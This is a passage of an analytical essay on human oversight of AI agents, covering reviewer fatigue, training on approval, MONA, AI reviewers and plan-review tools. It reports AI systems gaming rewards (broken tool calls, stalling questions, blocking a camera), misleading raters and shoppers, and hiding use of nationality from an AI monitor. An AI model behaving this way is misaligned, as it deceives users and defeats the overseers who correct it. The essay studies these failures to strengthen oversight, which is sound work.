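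But some faults are visible only to people who have done the work themselves. Suppose the copying command skips any record it can't read and still reports success. The manager would probably approve the plan "copy, check that the command succeeded, delete the backup" because its steps are in the right order, but a programmer who had once spent a day looking for missing records would not. People learn about many such faults by doing the work and having it go wrong, and they lose that experience when an agent does it for them. In Shen and Tamkin's experiment with a new programming library, the people who had used AI were furthest behind those who hadn't on questions about finding errors.

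The third claim in the chain, that oversight needs the skill people lose, is probably true of only some skills. Programmers who forget the details of a programming language lose little that they need for reviewing plans, but they are much less equipped to do it if they have forgotten, or never learned, how copies fail. Most studies of AI and skill don't separate these two kinds of skill, because they test whether people can do the whole task unaided.

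Researchers could test this directly by randomly assigning programmers to work with or without step-by-step suggestions for several months, then having them review agents' plans, some with a hidden fault. To remove most of the effects of habituation, the programmers would be rested, have only a few plans to read, and be warned that any of them might be faulty. If those who had worked with suggestions still found fewer faults, they would have lost or never gained some of the ability needed for oversight. If the groups differed only when they weren't warned, the problem would be how people pay attention at work.

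## What weaker review would do to training, and whether AI reviewers can replace it

If people do get worse at judging plans, the bad plans they approve may also affect how agents are trained. Developers train agents partly on users' reactions, so approving a bad plan today could make agents more likely to propose similar plans later. However, AI might solve this problem by reviewing plans itself.

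### A loop between reviewers and agents

Mitchell and colleagues describe a feedback loop that could develop without anyone intending it:

1. Tired or disengaged reviewers approve plans that read well, without examining them.
2. The developer counts these approvals as successes.
3. Training then favours whatever wins approval easily, such as confident summaries and simplified plans that people can skim.
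4. Such plans give people less reason to think, so their judgment weakens further.

Weak review could change what an agent learns. Suppose an alert reviewer approves 90% of sound plans and 10% of faulty ones, while a tired reviewer approves 90% and 60%. Replacing a faulty plan with a sound one then raises the chance of approval by 80 percentage points with the alert reviewer but only 30 with the tired one. An agent that makes sound plans five percentage points more often therefore gains 4 points of approval from the alert reviewer and 1.5 from the tired one. If a smoother summary adds 2 points whatever the plan, the agent still gains more from better plans under the alert reviewer, but under the tired one it gains more from polishing the summary.

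The first step has reasonable support, since reviewers do approve many faulty plans and dangerous commands. Much of this is probably habituation rather than lost ability, but the loop doesn't depend on the cause, because a mistaken approval affects training the same way whether it came from an expert who wasn't looking or a beginner who couldn't see the fault.

*Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes how Cursor, which makes a coding tool, trains its agent Composer on users' reactions. The company releases a version, turns users' responses into rewards, adjusts the model and tests it for regressions, and can release a new version as often as every five hours. In one comparison, this training increased the rate at which the agent's edits stayed in users' code by 2.28% and reduced dissatisfied follow-up messages by 3.13%. These are sensible measures,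 but a user who misses a fault in an edit may keep it and won't complain about it.

Composer found two ways to exploit its rewards. Cursor at first discarded cases in which the agent called a tool incorrectly, so Composer learned to avoid bad scores by making broken calls on tasks it was likely to fail. It also learned to put off risky edits by asking clarifying questions, because it couldn't lose points for code it hadn't written. Cursor fixed both problems. Jackson and colleagues argue that such cheating is hard to get away with, because real users want their work done and each attempt becomes a bug report. That is a good argument for failures users notice, and the clarifying questions did show up in monitoring as a drop in edits. But if users like a plan with a hidden fault, the same monitoring would record an improvement.

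### Whether training on approval teaches agents to mislead

The third step is harder to establish. The best-known evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained models to earn high scores from automatic stand-ins for human raters, then had people judge the models' answers under time limits. Training barely changed how often the models were right. But on questions about long stories, people accepted 65% of wrong answers after one version of the training, up from 41% before it. On programming problems, that share rose by 18 percentage points.

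*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, ICLR Blogposts) describes serious problems with this experiment. The model that assigned the rewards never saw the story. The model in training saw only a short extract, which in 86–88% of cases didn't contain enough information to answer the question. It therefore couldn't learn to answer correctly, only to sound convincing. When Chandna and colleagues gave both models the full story, and used a newer model that reasoned before answering, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%.

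When Chandna and colleagues put the missing-text problems back and kept the newer model, accuracy stayed near chance and didn't fall as the reward rose. So even a poorly informed judge doesn't reliably produce a misleading model. This weakens one possible defense of the original result, that a judge who hasn't seen the story resembles a reviewer who no longer understands the system. However, their check covered only one of the three set-ups and didn't repeat the tests with people. Chandna and colleagues accept the general risk, and say that training on users' feedback has already caused such problems in real products. Cursor also relies on users' feedback.

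*RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) provides better evidence, from chatbots that advise shoppers. Shoppers can't see some product features, such as a television's resolution, and have to ask. One chatbot was trained on ratings given right after the conversation, and it began claiming that products had features they lacked. Another was trained on ratings given after a simulation showed how the purchase turned out. The researchers then had 200 people shop with one chatbot or the other.

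| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after simulated outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction right after the conversation (1 to 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Satisfaction after learning the outcome (1 to 5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

People were equally happy with both chatbots until they found out what they had bought. A company that looked only at immediate ratings would have had no reason to prefer the honest one. Nobody in this experiment was tired or had lost any skill, so the problem can arise whenever people must rate advice before they know its consequences. The main weakness is that training used a language model in place of human raters, who might have been harder to please.

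The fourth step is conjecture. No experiment has compared agents trained on approvals from tired reviewers with agents trained on approvals from rested ones, then checked whether people who work with the first kind get worse at reviewing. The loop is also limited because developers train and test agents in other ways, and a summary can't make a program pass a test it would otherwise fail. The loop is most plausible for qualities that no test covers and that users discover late, such as whether a plan leaves a usable backup.

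### The objections Mitchell and colleagues consider

The first objection is that the effects on people are modest and will fade as they get used to agents. Mitchell and colleagues reply that authorizing actions is harder than evaluating search results, that reports of people struggling to stay engaged are accumulating, and that agents are changing too fast for people to adapt. They cite research in which improving a model's reasoning made it more likely to invent tools or misreport what tools had done. Their point about the speed of change is the most useful, because a reviewer who has learned one model's typical mistakes may be unprepared for those of the next. But they also rely on EEG results from essay writing, which are weak evidence of lost ability.

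Mitchell and colleagues only partly agree that better tools, such as clearer explanations and logs, would solve this problem. They argue that people need judgment to use an explanation, and that explanations can be wrong or make people trust an agent too much. Better displays also can't fix a shift that is too long or a reviewer who doesn't know the subject. The small experiments on web agents give their argument some support, since a clearer display made people faster but not noticeably more accurate.

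The third objection is that well-aligned AI, meaning AI that reliably does what people want, won't need vigilant overseers. Mitchell and colleagues answer that nobody has demonstrated such a system and that safety rules require oversight now. They also doubt that perfect agents are possible, because different users want conflicting things. People also tend to prefer fluent and agreeable answers, which undermines attempts to align agents by training them on people's preferences. They add that developers are replacing human feedback with feedback from AI, which makes people less likely to correct the system.

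If AI supplies the feedback, tired people have less influence on training, and the loop Mitchell and colleagues describe gets weaker. Whether that is an improvement depends on how well the AI judges plans and what it was trained on. An AI judge trained on tired people's approvals could pass on their mistakes.

### Letting the overseer supply the foresight

Some proposals for training agents would depend on an overseer's long-range judgment far more than current methods do. One is myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), which Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) developed at Google DeepMind.

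It is a form of reinforcement learning, in which an agent tries actions and training makes the rewarded ones more likely. Ordinary reinforcement learning gives an action credit for rewards that arrive many steps later. This teaches agents to plan, but also to set up ways of cheating. In one of the researchers' test games, an agent is supposed to push a single block into a hole, and a camera ends the game when it detects a block going in. With ordinary training, the agent learned to block the camera's view with one of the blocks and then score twice.

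Under MONA, training ignores later rewards. For an action *a* in a situation *s*, the agent receives

*R*(*s*, *a*) = *r*ᴵ(*s*, *a*) + *r*ᴬ(*s*, *a*),

where *r*ᴵ is the immediate reward and *r*ᴬ is the overseer's estimate of how much the action improves what can happen later. The overseer must make this estimate without seeing what the action actually led to. Blocking the camera earns nothing at once and looks pointless to the overseer, so the agent doesn't learn to do it, even if the overseer has never thought of that trick.

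MONA also worked with language models. In one experiment, a model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. Ordinary training taught it to write correct tests that were so easy almost any program would pass. The model trained with MONA earned less of the measured reward but wrote programs that did better on tests it hadn't seen.

The cost is that the agent's foresight is only as good as the overseer's. In the database job, deleting the old backup is worth 5 at once and compressing the logs is worth 2. Suppose copying damages records one time in five. After the deletion, the remaining steps are worth 4 + 3, minus an expected loss of 20 × 0.2 = 4, which leaves 3. After the compression, they are worth 3 + 4 = 7. The rewards for the first step then depend on how far the overseer looks:

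| Overseer | Reward for deleting the backup | Reward for compressing the logs |
|---|---|---|
| Sees the whole plan and its risk | 5 + 3 = 8 | 2 + 7 = 9 |
| Sees only one step ahead | 5 + 4 = 9 | 2 + 3 = 5 |

The short-sighted overseer sees that copying comes next but doesn't ask what happens if it goes wrong, so the agent learns in training to delete backups first. Even an overseer who reads the whole plan would rate the deletion higher, at 10 against 9 for the compression, if they mistakenly thought copying fails only one time in ten.

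Ordinary reinforcement learning could eventually correct this error if someone recorded the lost data as a penalty, because training would then discourage the deletion that caused it. MONA deliberately keeps later outcomes from affecting how earlier actions are rewarded, because that is also how agents learn to block cameras. If overseers' judgment weakened, MONA agents would become worse planners, and it would be harder to catch ordinary agents cheating.

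Farquhar and colleagues tested the effect of poorer foresight by adding random noise to a perfect overseer's ratings in the camera game. With more noise, the short-sighted agent did the task less reliably. Training it to look a few steps further ahead restored good performance, and there was still a range of lookahead in which it didn't cheat. This is encouraging, but people's mistakes aren't random, and reviewers who consistently favour short, familiar plans would teach an agent to write them.

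*Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (Heath, 2026) used the same game to test imperfect overseers that were themselves trained models. Heath found no cheating with the best of these overseers, but the agent did the task properly in only 11.9% of games, compared with 99.9% under a perfect overseer. The agent was trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original work, so the low figure may reflect the short training more than the overseer's faults.

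MONA wouldn't break the loop that Mitchell and colleagues describe, either. It prevents cheating that takes several steps, but an agent can still gain by making a single step sound better than it is. Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge this and advise developers to keep each step small enough for the overseer to evaluate accurately. As overseers got worse, the steps would have to shrink. The researchers don't recommend the method for today's systems, partly because using it means giving up good strategies that people can't understand.

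They also assume that judging a plan is easier than making one. If an overseer could approve steps only in jobs they could finish themselves, agents could do little that people couldn't. But if people are as poor at choosing between plans as the experiment by Balepur and colleagues suggests, judging them may still be too hard. Farquhar and colleagues therefore consider letting the overseer consult a more powerful predictor.

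### How well AI forecasts

AI is now a powerful predictor, at least for questions with clear answers. The forecasting site Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports how the gap between the two teams has changed.

| Season | Professionals' lead, in points per question |
|---|---|
| July–September 2024 | 11.3 |
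| October–December 2024 | 8.9 |
| January–March 2025 | 17.7 |
| April–June 2025 | 20.0 |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 |

The latest lead is not statistically significant (p = 0.935). The best individuals are still people. When Wilson ranked everyone separately, people took the top four places and six of the top ten, down from nine of the top ten a season earlier.

Other evidence supports the same conclusion. In July 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* compared AI with superforecasters, people with outstanding records of predicting events. The institute last collected its human forecasts in 2024, so the comparison is less direct than the one at Metaculus. Alexander (2026), in *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, describes start-up founders whose systems reportedly made large profits, including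 one that turned $35 into $2 million on a prediction market. Alexander believes them, but people whose bots lost money were presumably less willing to discuss their results.

Forecasting consequences is part of long-horizon judgment, and in these results AI went from clearly worse than professional forecasters to level with them in about a year. Most people who review agents are not professional forecasters, so on questions like these they would probably do better to rely on a good bot's forecast than on their own.

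In a forecasting contest, though, the organizers write the questions, while whoever reviews a plan has to think of them. A good bot could estimate how often copying damages records, but someone or something first has to ask what would be left to restore them from. Thinking of such questions may be the hardest part of the review.

### The case for AI reviewers

If AI can also learn to ask such questions, the argument for AI reviewers is strong. An AI reviewer can check the thousandth command as closely as the first and read a long plan in seconds. It doesn't lose skill through lack of practice, and a company can test it on thousands of plans with known faults, more than a person could get through. The fourth claim in the chain, that oversight gets worse when people's judgment does, would then be false even if the first three were true.

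AI could also help people review instead of replacing them. In the shopping experiment, people's immediate ratings had no detectable relationship with how useful the dishonest chatbot's advice had been. Once they learned the outcome, they rated the dishonest chatbot much lower than the honest one, so they could judge well enough when they didn't have to predict. A simulation might let the programmer judge a plan by its outcome too, by running the database job with some damaged records and showing what was left afterwards.

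Farquhar and colleagues are wary of showing overseers outcomes, for a reason that came up in another of their experiments. A model had to summarize loan applications without mentioning nationality, then accept or reject the applicants using only the summaries. The researchers arranged the data so that using nationality raised the model's score. In one version, a fixed copy of an AI model made the decisions instead, and its results determined the reward for the summaries. The model in training learned to hint at nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the fixed copy picked up the hint.

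This conflicts with the results of Liang and colleagues less than it seems. Their simulation revealed a fact that the chatbot's words couldn't change, such as a television's resolution. In the loan experiment, the summary went into the simulation and influenced the result. Simulated outcomes are therefore safest when nothing the agent writes to persuade people can enter the simulation.

The loan experiment also included an AI reviewer, which read everything the model wrote and penalized any mention of nationality. With ordinary training, the model's decisions came to depend on nationality, but the reviewer missed this and gave almost no penalties. The researchers once accidentally reversed the penalty, so that mentioning nationality earned a reward, and the model still hid it. The penalty therefore wasn't the reason the model hid its use of nationality. The model and the reviewer were both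 versions of Gemini 1.5 Flash, which is now old. A current reviewer would probably catch more, though a current agent would also be better at hiding things.

AI judges can share people's weaknesses too. Balepur and colleagues tested six models that developers use to score answers during training, and found that they did little better than chance at predicting which plan would help people. If an agent and its reviewer come from the same company and learned from similar data, they may well overlook the same faults.

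### What would be left for people to judge

The usual argument against replacing human reviewers with AI is that a person must still set the goals, weigh the values at stake and decide when to distrust the AI reviewer, though some of these claims are stronger than others.

Goals are the clearest case. Farquhar and colleagues imagine an overseer of the loan model who uses a prediction market to rate its summaries. Traders might notice the hidden nationality, correctly predict that the model will score well, and bid the price up. The overseer would then reward the behaviour the rules were meant to prevent. Better forecasting wouldn't help, because the traders weren't asked whether the method was acceptable. Someone has to say what is off limits, though that may take less expertise than checking a plan.

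Values can change the right decision even when the forecast is perfect. In the database job, deleting the backup is better than compressing the logs by 3 if the copying works, but losing the data if it fails subtracts *L*. Compressing the logs is better when the chance of failure exceeds 3/*L*, which is 15% if *L* is 20. If the records belong to hospital patients and *L* is 60, it is 5%. A 10% chance of failure therefore favours deletion in the first case and compression in the second. People can state such values in advance, and an AI reviewer could apply them to thousands of plans. But people need some foresight to set them well, since it is hard to say how bad a loss would be without knowing what depends on the data.

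People can sometimes use an AI reviewer's track record to decide when to distrust it, even if their own judgment is no better than the reviewer's. In the Metaculus comparison, the ten best bots tied with the professionals, but a team of all 274 bots trailed them by 12 points per question. Someone who can't forecast at all could use past scores to choose the better team. This works when outcomes are clear and arrive soon, but it works badly for plans whose harm appears years later. Past scores may also mislead if developers have since trained agents to satisfy that reviewer.

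A person who checks the plans an AI reviewer has passed can end up rejecting many more sound plans than faulty ones. Suppose 100 of 1,000 plans are faulty, and the AI reviewer catches 90 of them without rejecting any sound ones. The person then checks 910 plans, 10 of them faulty. If they catch half of the faulty plans and wrongly reject 10% of the sound ones, they stop 5 faulty plans and 90 sound ones. The check is worthwhile only if a missed fault does more than 18 times as much harm as a false alarm. If the person's judgment weakens until they catch only a quarter of the faulty plans, that threshold rises to 36 times. Having a person check every plan therefore becomes harder to justify as human judgment weakens and AI reviewers improve.

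For most routine work, then, the case for AI reviewers is probably stronger than the case for having a person approve every action. Human judgment still matters for choosing the reviewer, defining what counts as a fault and investigating odd figures. Cursor's engineers, for example, noticed that Composer was making fewer edits and traced the problem to its rewards. A company needs far fewer people for this work than for approving commands. But they must know the work well enough to recognize a strange result, and they would have to learn it somewhere other than in the routine reviews that AI had taken over.

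## Designs and working practices meant to preserve judgment

A remedy for poor review can make people pay more attention to a plan, help them catch more of its faults, or preserve their ability to judge future plans. Achieving one of these doesn't guarantee the others. A prompt that slows people down might get them to read every step without helping them find the bad one, and a display that points out the bad step might leave them less able to find the next one without help. The experiments on plan review have measured attention and the quality of a single review. Evidence on later skill comes mostly from teaching tools, such as the chess alerts that left students to find the move themselves and the guided school tutor that gave hints.

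### Asking people about the AI's plan

Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) tested whether questions about a plan make people more critical of it. They gave 214 people five writing tasks, such as analyzing product reviews and tidying up council meeting minutes. Everyone saw the same plans and drafts, which GPT-4o had written beforehand. Three of the five plans contained a planted error (a wrong step, a missing step, or irrelevant steps), and their drafts repeated it.

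People first rated how ready the plan and draft were to use. What happened next depended on their group:

- The *assumptions* group picked a step and said what the AI must have assumed when it wrote that step, choosing from a list or using their own words.
- The *what-if* group picked the most critical step and said what would happen if it failed or changed.
- A third group answered both kinds of question, starting with assumptions.
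- The control group just clicked a button to proceed.

Everyone then rated the work again and wrote feedback on it. The researchers counted people as over-relying on the AI if they accepted work that contained an error.

Overreliance was lowest in the assumptions group and highest in the what-if group, and only these two groups differed significantly (p = 0.008). Ghosh and colleagues conclude that the assumptions question "most effectively reduced overreliance". But it did not reduce overreliance significantly compared with no question, so the difference between the two groups could partly reflect harm from the what-if question.

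A second analysis, which adjusts for differences between people and tasks, ranks the conditions in the reverse order of the raw results, although the paper describes the two as consistent. Its accuracy estimates are 33% with the assumptions question, 42% with both questions, 52% with neither question and 58% with the what-if question. The most likely explanation is that this analysis counted mistakes as correct answers, because it also shows people doing better on the plans with errors, while the raw results show them doing worse. If so, the true figures would be 67% with the assumptions question and 48% with neither question. That would be a useful improvement, but it was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons (p = 0.33).

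People who answered both kinds of question rated them as more helpful than people who answered only one kind did, but they didn't rely on the AI significantly less than the other groups. Ghosh and colleagues suggest that combining the questions added mental effort and divided people's attention too much. People found the pair more demanding than the assumptions question alone, but the researchers didn't test whether that was why adding the second question had so little effect. According to the paper's summary, users found the what-if question more helpful than the assumptions question, but the difference wasn't significant. In separate interviews with 12 people who had tried each question, six preferred the assumptions question and four preferred the what-if question.

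The interviews suggest how such questions might work. Five of the 12 people had gone straight to the draft, and three had used the plan only for reference. When asked the questions, people went back to steps they had skipped, and often to the source documents. After the questions, one person who had skimmed the draft without knowing how to check it noticed that the AI had assumed it had information that wasn't in the documents. Ghosh and colleagues didn't test whether people kept asking such questions once the software stopped prompting them.

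### Waypoint

*WAYPOINT* (Felder, Cena and Chen, 2026) puts the assumptions into the plan. The researchers first interviewed ten software practitioners about how they reviewed agents' plans. Six skimmed plans, limited the time they spent on them or approved them without careful review. Five had accepted plans they didn't fully understand, often because they could undo the change or expected to check the result later. One of them said that reading a section they had skipped would have saved 30 minutes when the software was released.

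Careful reading of the plan would not always have helped. One agent proposed a connection that a network restriction made impossible. Another team had recorded the restriction deep in its own wiki, and nothing in the plan showed that the agent hadn't seen it.

Waypoint is an extension for a code editor that works with existing agents. It instructs the agent to write a plan with these parts:

- the limits of the job, and any sources the agent could not reach;
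- the important assumptions, each labelled according to whether the agent saw evidence in the code, took it from a named outside source, plans to test it, or is merely asserting it;
- the main decisions, with the alternatives the agent rejected;
- checks at the end of each phase, some for the agent to run and some for a person to judge.

Code-level detail is hidden until the reviewer opens it. The reviewer can comment on any passage, reject an assumption, edit the text or add a check, then return the plan for revision or accept it. Any assumption the reviewer doesn't reject counts as accepted. Felder and colleagues chose this to avoid a series of confirmations that people would click through, but as a result the record doesn't show whether the reviewer read an accepted assumption and considered it.

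Sixteen developers then each planned two new features for a bookmark manager they had never worked on. They planned one feature with Waypoint and the other with the ordinary plan mode of Claude Code or Codex, OpenAI's coding agent. Afterwards, agents built all 32 features from the accepted plans without human help.

| Measure | Waypoint | Ordinary plan mode |
|---|---|---|
| Average time to review and revise a plan | 18.0 minutes | 8.2 minutes |
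| Comments and requests, all kinds | 83 | 54 |
| About tests, checks or evidence | 20 | 6 |
| About what the software must do | 15 | 7 |
| About how the plan was presented | 7 | 12 |
| Versions that passed every test of the requested feature | 16 of 16 | 16 of 16 |
| Average test cases the agent added | 7.6 | 3.3 |
| Average time to build the feature | 21.7 minutes | 15.0 minutes |
| Average cost of building it | $4.15 | $3.29 |

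With Waypoint, developers made nearly three times as many comments about behaviour and verification and took a little over twice as long, including the time agents spent revising the plans. Developers were still selective, and in seven of the 32 sessions they accepted the plan without requesting or questioning anything.

The experiment doesn't show that Waypoint led to better software. Every version passed every test of the requested features, and so did 16 versions that agents built without a plan. The tests were therefore too easy to reveal a difference. One version from ordinary plan mode passed even though the agent had stopped before building the planned web and mobile parts.

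Waypoint did better on other measures. Agents carried out 31 of the 33 checkable requests that reviewers had added to Waypoint plans, compared with 11 of 18 for ordinary plans. Two of the ordinary versions broke a test that had passed before, and none of the Waypoint versions did. But Waypoint also tells the agent to run the checks and record the evidence while it builds, so these results may come more from the agent's instructions than from better review.

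The developers felt more ready to let the agent go ahead with a Waypoint plan (3.88 on a five-point scale, compared with 3.38), and 15 of the 16 said Waypoint helped them better understand what the agent would do. Their scores on a three-question quiz about the code and the plan did not differ significantly, though such a short quiz could easily miss a real gain. More confidence is reasonable if the plans were better, but people in the earlier studies of web agents became more confident in wrong answers when a display was clearer. Felder and colleagues planted no faults in the plans, so their study doesn't show whether Waypoint helps people stop a bad one.

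Ten more minutes of review is worthwhile for a risky job. If a fault would take five hours to repair, the longer review saves time overall when it prevents such a fault in more than one in 30 jobs. Few small changes carry that much risk, and one participant said they would use the faster plan mode for a minor bug fix.

### One database change, reviewed twice

The agent moving the customer database could ask for permission five times: to check the free disk space, delete the old backup, copy the records, confirm that the copying command succeeded, and switch the application to the new server. The programmer approves the deletion because the disk is nearly full and the backup is a month old, and approves the other four requests because they look routine. Each answer is defensible, but nobody has asked what happens if the copying goes wrong after the backup is gone.

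Now suppose the agent submits a plan in a format like Waypoint's, with a separate entry for steps that nobody can undo.

| Entry | What the agent wrote | The programmer's response |
|---|---|---|
| Assumption, with evidence from the server settings | The old backup is the only full backup | Asks what would be left to restore from |
| Assumption, without evidence | The copying command reports any record it can't read | Adds a check that compares the records on both servers |
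| Rejected alternative | Compress old log files to free space, which is slower | Chooses this instead |
| Irreversible step | Delete the backup before copying | Moves this to the end, after the comparison |

The programmer still knows no more about databases, but the first and last entries together make the danger much easier to see, and the third describes a way to avoid it that the programmer might not have thought of.

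The format has two weaknesses. The agent writes the list, and if it leaves out the assumption about unreadable records, a programmer who has never seen a copying command skip records will probably miss the problem too. The agent might also depart from the plan and delete the backup early, so the deletion should still need its own permission prompt when the agent tries to run it. The programmer is more likely to read that prompt if it is the only one.

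### Making a plan before seeing the AI's

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see. According to *First Impressions* (2026), even AI summaries of product reviews influenced shoppers most when they came before the reviews themselves. One remedy, which Mitchell and colleagues recommend, is to have overseers record their own view before they see the AI's. They add that this leaves a record for later audits.

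The evidence from experts is mixed. In *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022), 19 veterinary radiologists used an AI tool to examine 40 X-rays of dogs. Eleven saw the tool's results along with the image, and eight had to enter a provisional diagnosis before seeing them. On the findings experts were most likely to agree about, those who diagnosed first were more accurate when the AI was wrong (66% compared with 62%) but less accurate when it was right (94% compared with 96%).

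With those figures, diagnosing first improves overall accuracy only if the AI is wrong more than a third of the time, and this AI was wrong on about 6% of all findings. With so few radiologists, the differences could easily be due to chance, but their direction makes sense because people who rely less on AI advice will also miss some of the good advice. *From Evidence to Decision* (2024) describes the same trade-off in other research.

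Diagnosing first took no longer on average, probably in part because the radiologists changed only about 5% of the diagnoses on which they and the AI disagreed. People in other studies held to their first answers much less firmly. In *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), pathology experts who had already recorded a judgment still moved towards the AI's figure, whether or not that made them more accurate, and time pressure strengthened the effect. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), 27 people answered questions before seeing an AI's answer. When the two answers differed, people switched to the AI's 82% of the time if they were least confident in their own, and 36% of the time if they were most confident. A programmer who has never learned to plan a database move will probably write a hesitant plan and then drop it, so answering first may do least for the people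 with the weakest judgment.

Judgment also takes time. *Investigating the Effects of LLM Use on Critical Thinking Under Time Constraints* (Zhi, Kumar and Lee, 2026) asked 393 people to play city council members deciding whether to accept a company's offer to deal with water it had contaminated. Participants had seven documents, some unreliable or irrelevant, and wrote an essay defending their decision. Some had a chatbot from the start, some only for the last third of the time, and some not at all.

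With 30 minutes for the task, people who began alone and got a chatbot later tended to write better essays than people who had it from the start. Their essays were also less one-sided than those of people who never had it, and made a similar number of arguments. People who had the chatbot from the start remembered less of the documents than people who never had it. With ten minutes, however, people who had the chatbot from the start wrote better essays than those who began alone, so starting alone could backfire for a reviewer who has ten minutes to check a plan.

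None of these experiments involved an agent's plan. Writing a full plan first would also take up much of the time the agent was supposed to save. A quicker option would be to note, before opening the agent's plan, what must still be true when the work is finished and which steps nobody could undo. This would at least give people regular practice in thinking ahead, so it might help preserve their skill. Zhi and colleagues cite an experiment in which a language model's explanations of maths problems improved test scores most when students had tried the problems first.

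### Reviewing whole units of work

Another proposal is for the agent to finish a logical unit of work and then present all the changes together. This reduces the number of requests, which should slow habituation, and lets the reviewer see how the steps affect one another. But the reviewer also finds mistakes later. In the database job, a review of the finished work would come too late to save the backup, so each unit has to end before any step that can't be undone.

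The evidence is mostly about what people prefer. In the survey by Shukla and colleagues, 11 of 21 engineers preferred an agent to check in at important milestones. They also cite a study in which 81% of 48 people preferred intermediate checkpoints over a single confirmation at the end. Neither result shows whether people catch more mistakes with checkpoints.

Shukla and colleagues also built an agent, Hedwig, that uses a developer's past decisions to choose when to ask for approval. They tested it with simulated developers. For a cautious one, Hedwig asked about all four of the changes that an AI judge rated as needing review, while Claude Code, with the same preferences written down as rules, asked about only two. But Hedwig also asks less often about a file after a developer has approved several changes to it, so a developer who approved those changes without reading them would be asked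 about even fewer.

### Planting errors

A company can plant some bad actions to test whether reviewers are careful, which approval rates don't show. Anthropic did this with its fake dangerous command. Mitchell and colleagues suggest running such tests routinely and responding to missed errors with a break, a change of reviewer or retraining, but they don't test the idea.

Planted errors might also improve reviews if people learn what they missed. In the experiment with short Python tasks, seeing how their code had failed helped people, but perhaps only briefly, so a company would probably have to keep planting errors. That experiment did not include a regular programme of planted errors.

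Planting errors to test reviewers also poses practical difficulties. A score based on a few planted errors is imprecise. If a reviewer catches five out of ten, the true rate could be anywhere from 19% to 81%, and even 20 out of 40 leaves a range of 34% to 66%. Reviewers may learn to spot the kinds of errors the company plants and overlook others. Mitchell and colleagues warn that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge people's performance. The company also has to make sure approving a planted error does no damage.

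### Changing reviewers and practising without AI

If vigilance really did drop late in Anthropic's test sessions, that is a reason to expect rotating reviewers to help, since a fresh reviewer hasn't spent the day approving harmless commands. But someone taking over a half-finished agent session would lack context and need time to catch up, as plant operators did at the start of a shift.

Mitchell and colleagues propose rotating reviewers between tasks and having each person alternate between doing the same work with and without AI, but they test neither practice. The doctors in the Polish and Japanese colonoscopy studies did alternate between working with and without AI. However, neither study included doctors who used AI every time for comparison, so we can't tell whether alternating protected anyone's skill.

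Aviation has used practice as a remedy the longest. In 2013, the US Federal Aviation Administration advised airlines to encourage pilots to fly by hand when appropriate, because constant use of automatic systems doesn't maintain that skill. But the 747 pilots struggled mainly to keep track of the flight without the computer, which is a different skill. Training with puzzling instrument readings made no detectable difference, perhaps because the failures were too familiar.

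For people who oversee agents, the equivalent of hand flying would be typing commands, which is probably less important to preserve than judgment. It would make more sense to have them practice on a test system, planning a database move or restoring a database from a backup, with a different fault each time. This would also take less time than doing real jobs by hand. If a job takes a programmer one hour with an agent and six without, doing one job in ten by hand raises the average from 1 hour to 1.5. Mitchell and colleagues recommend regular work without AI but don't test how much of it people need, and the aviation studies can't be used to set a figure for software.
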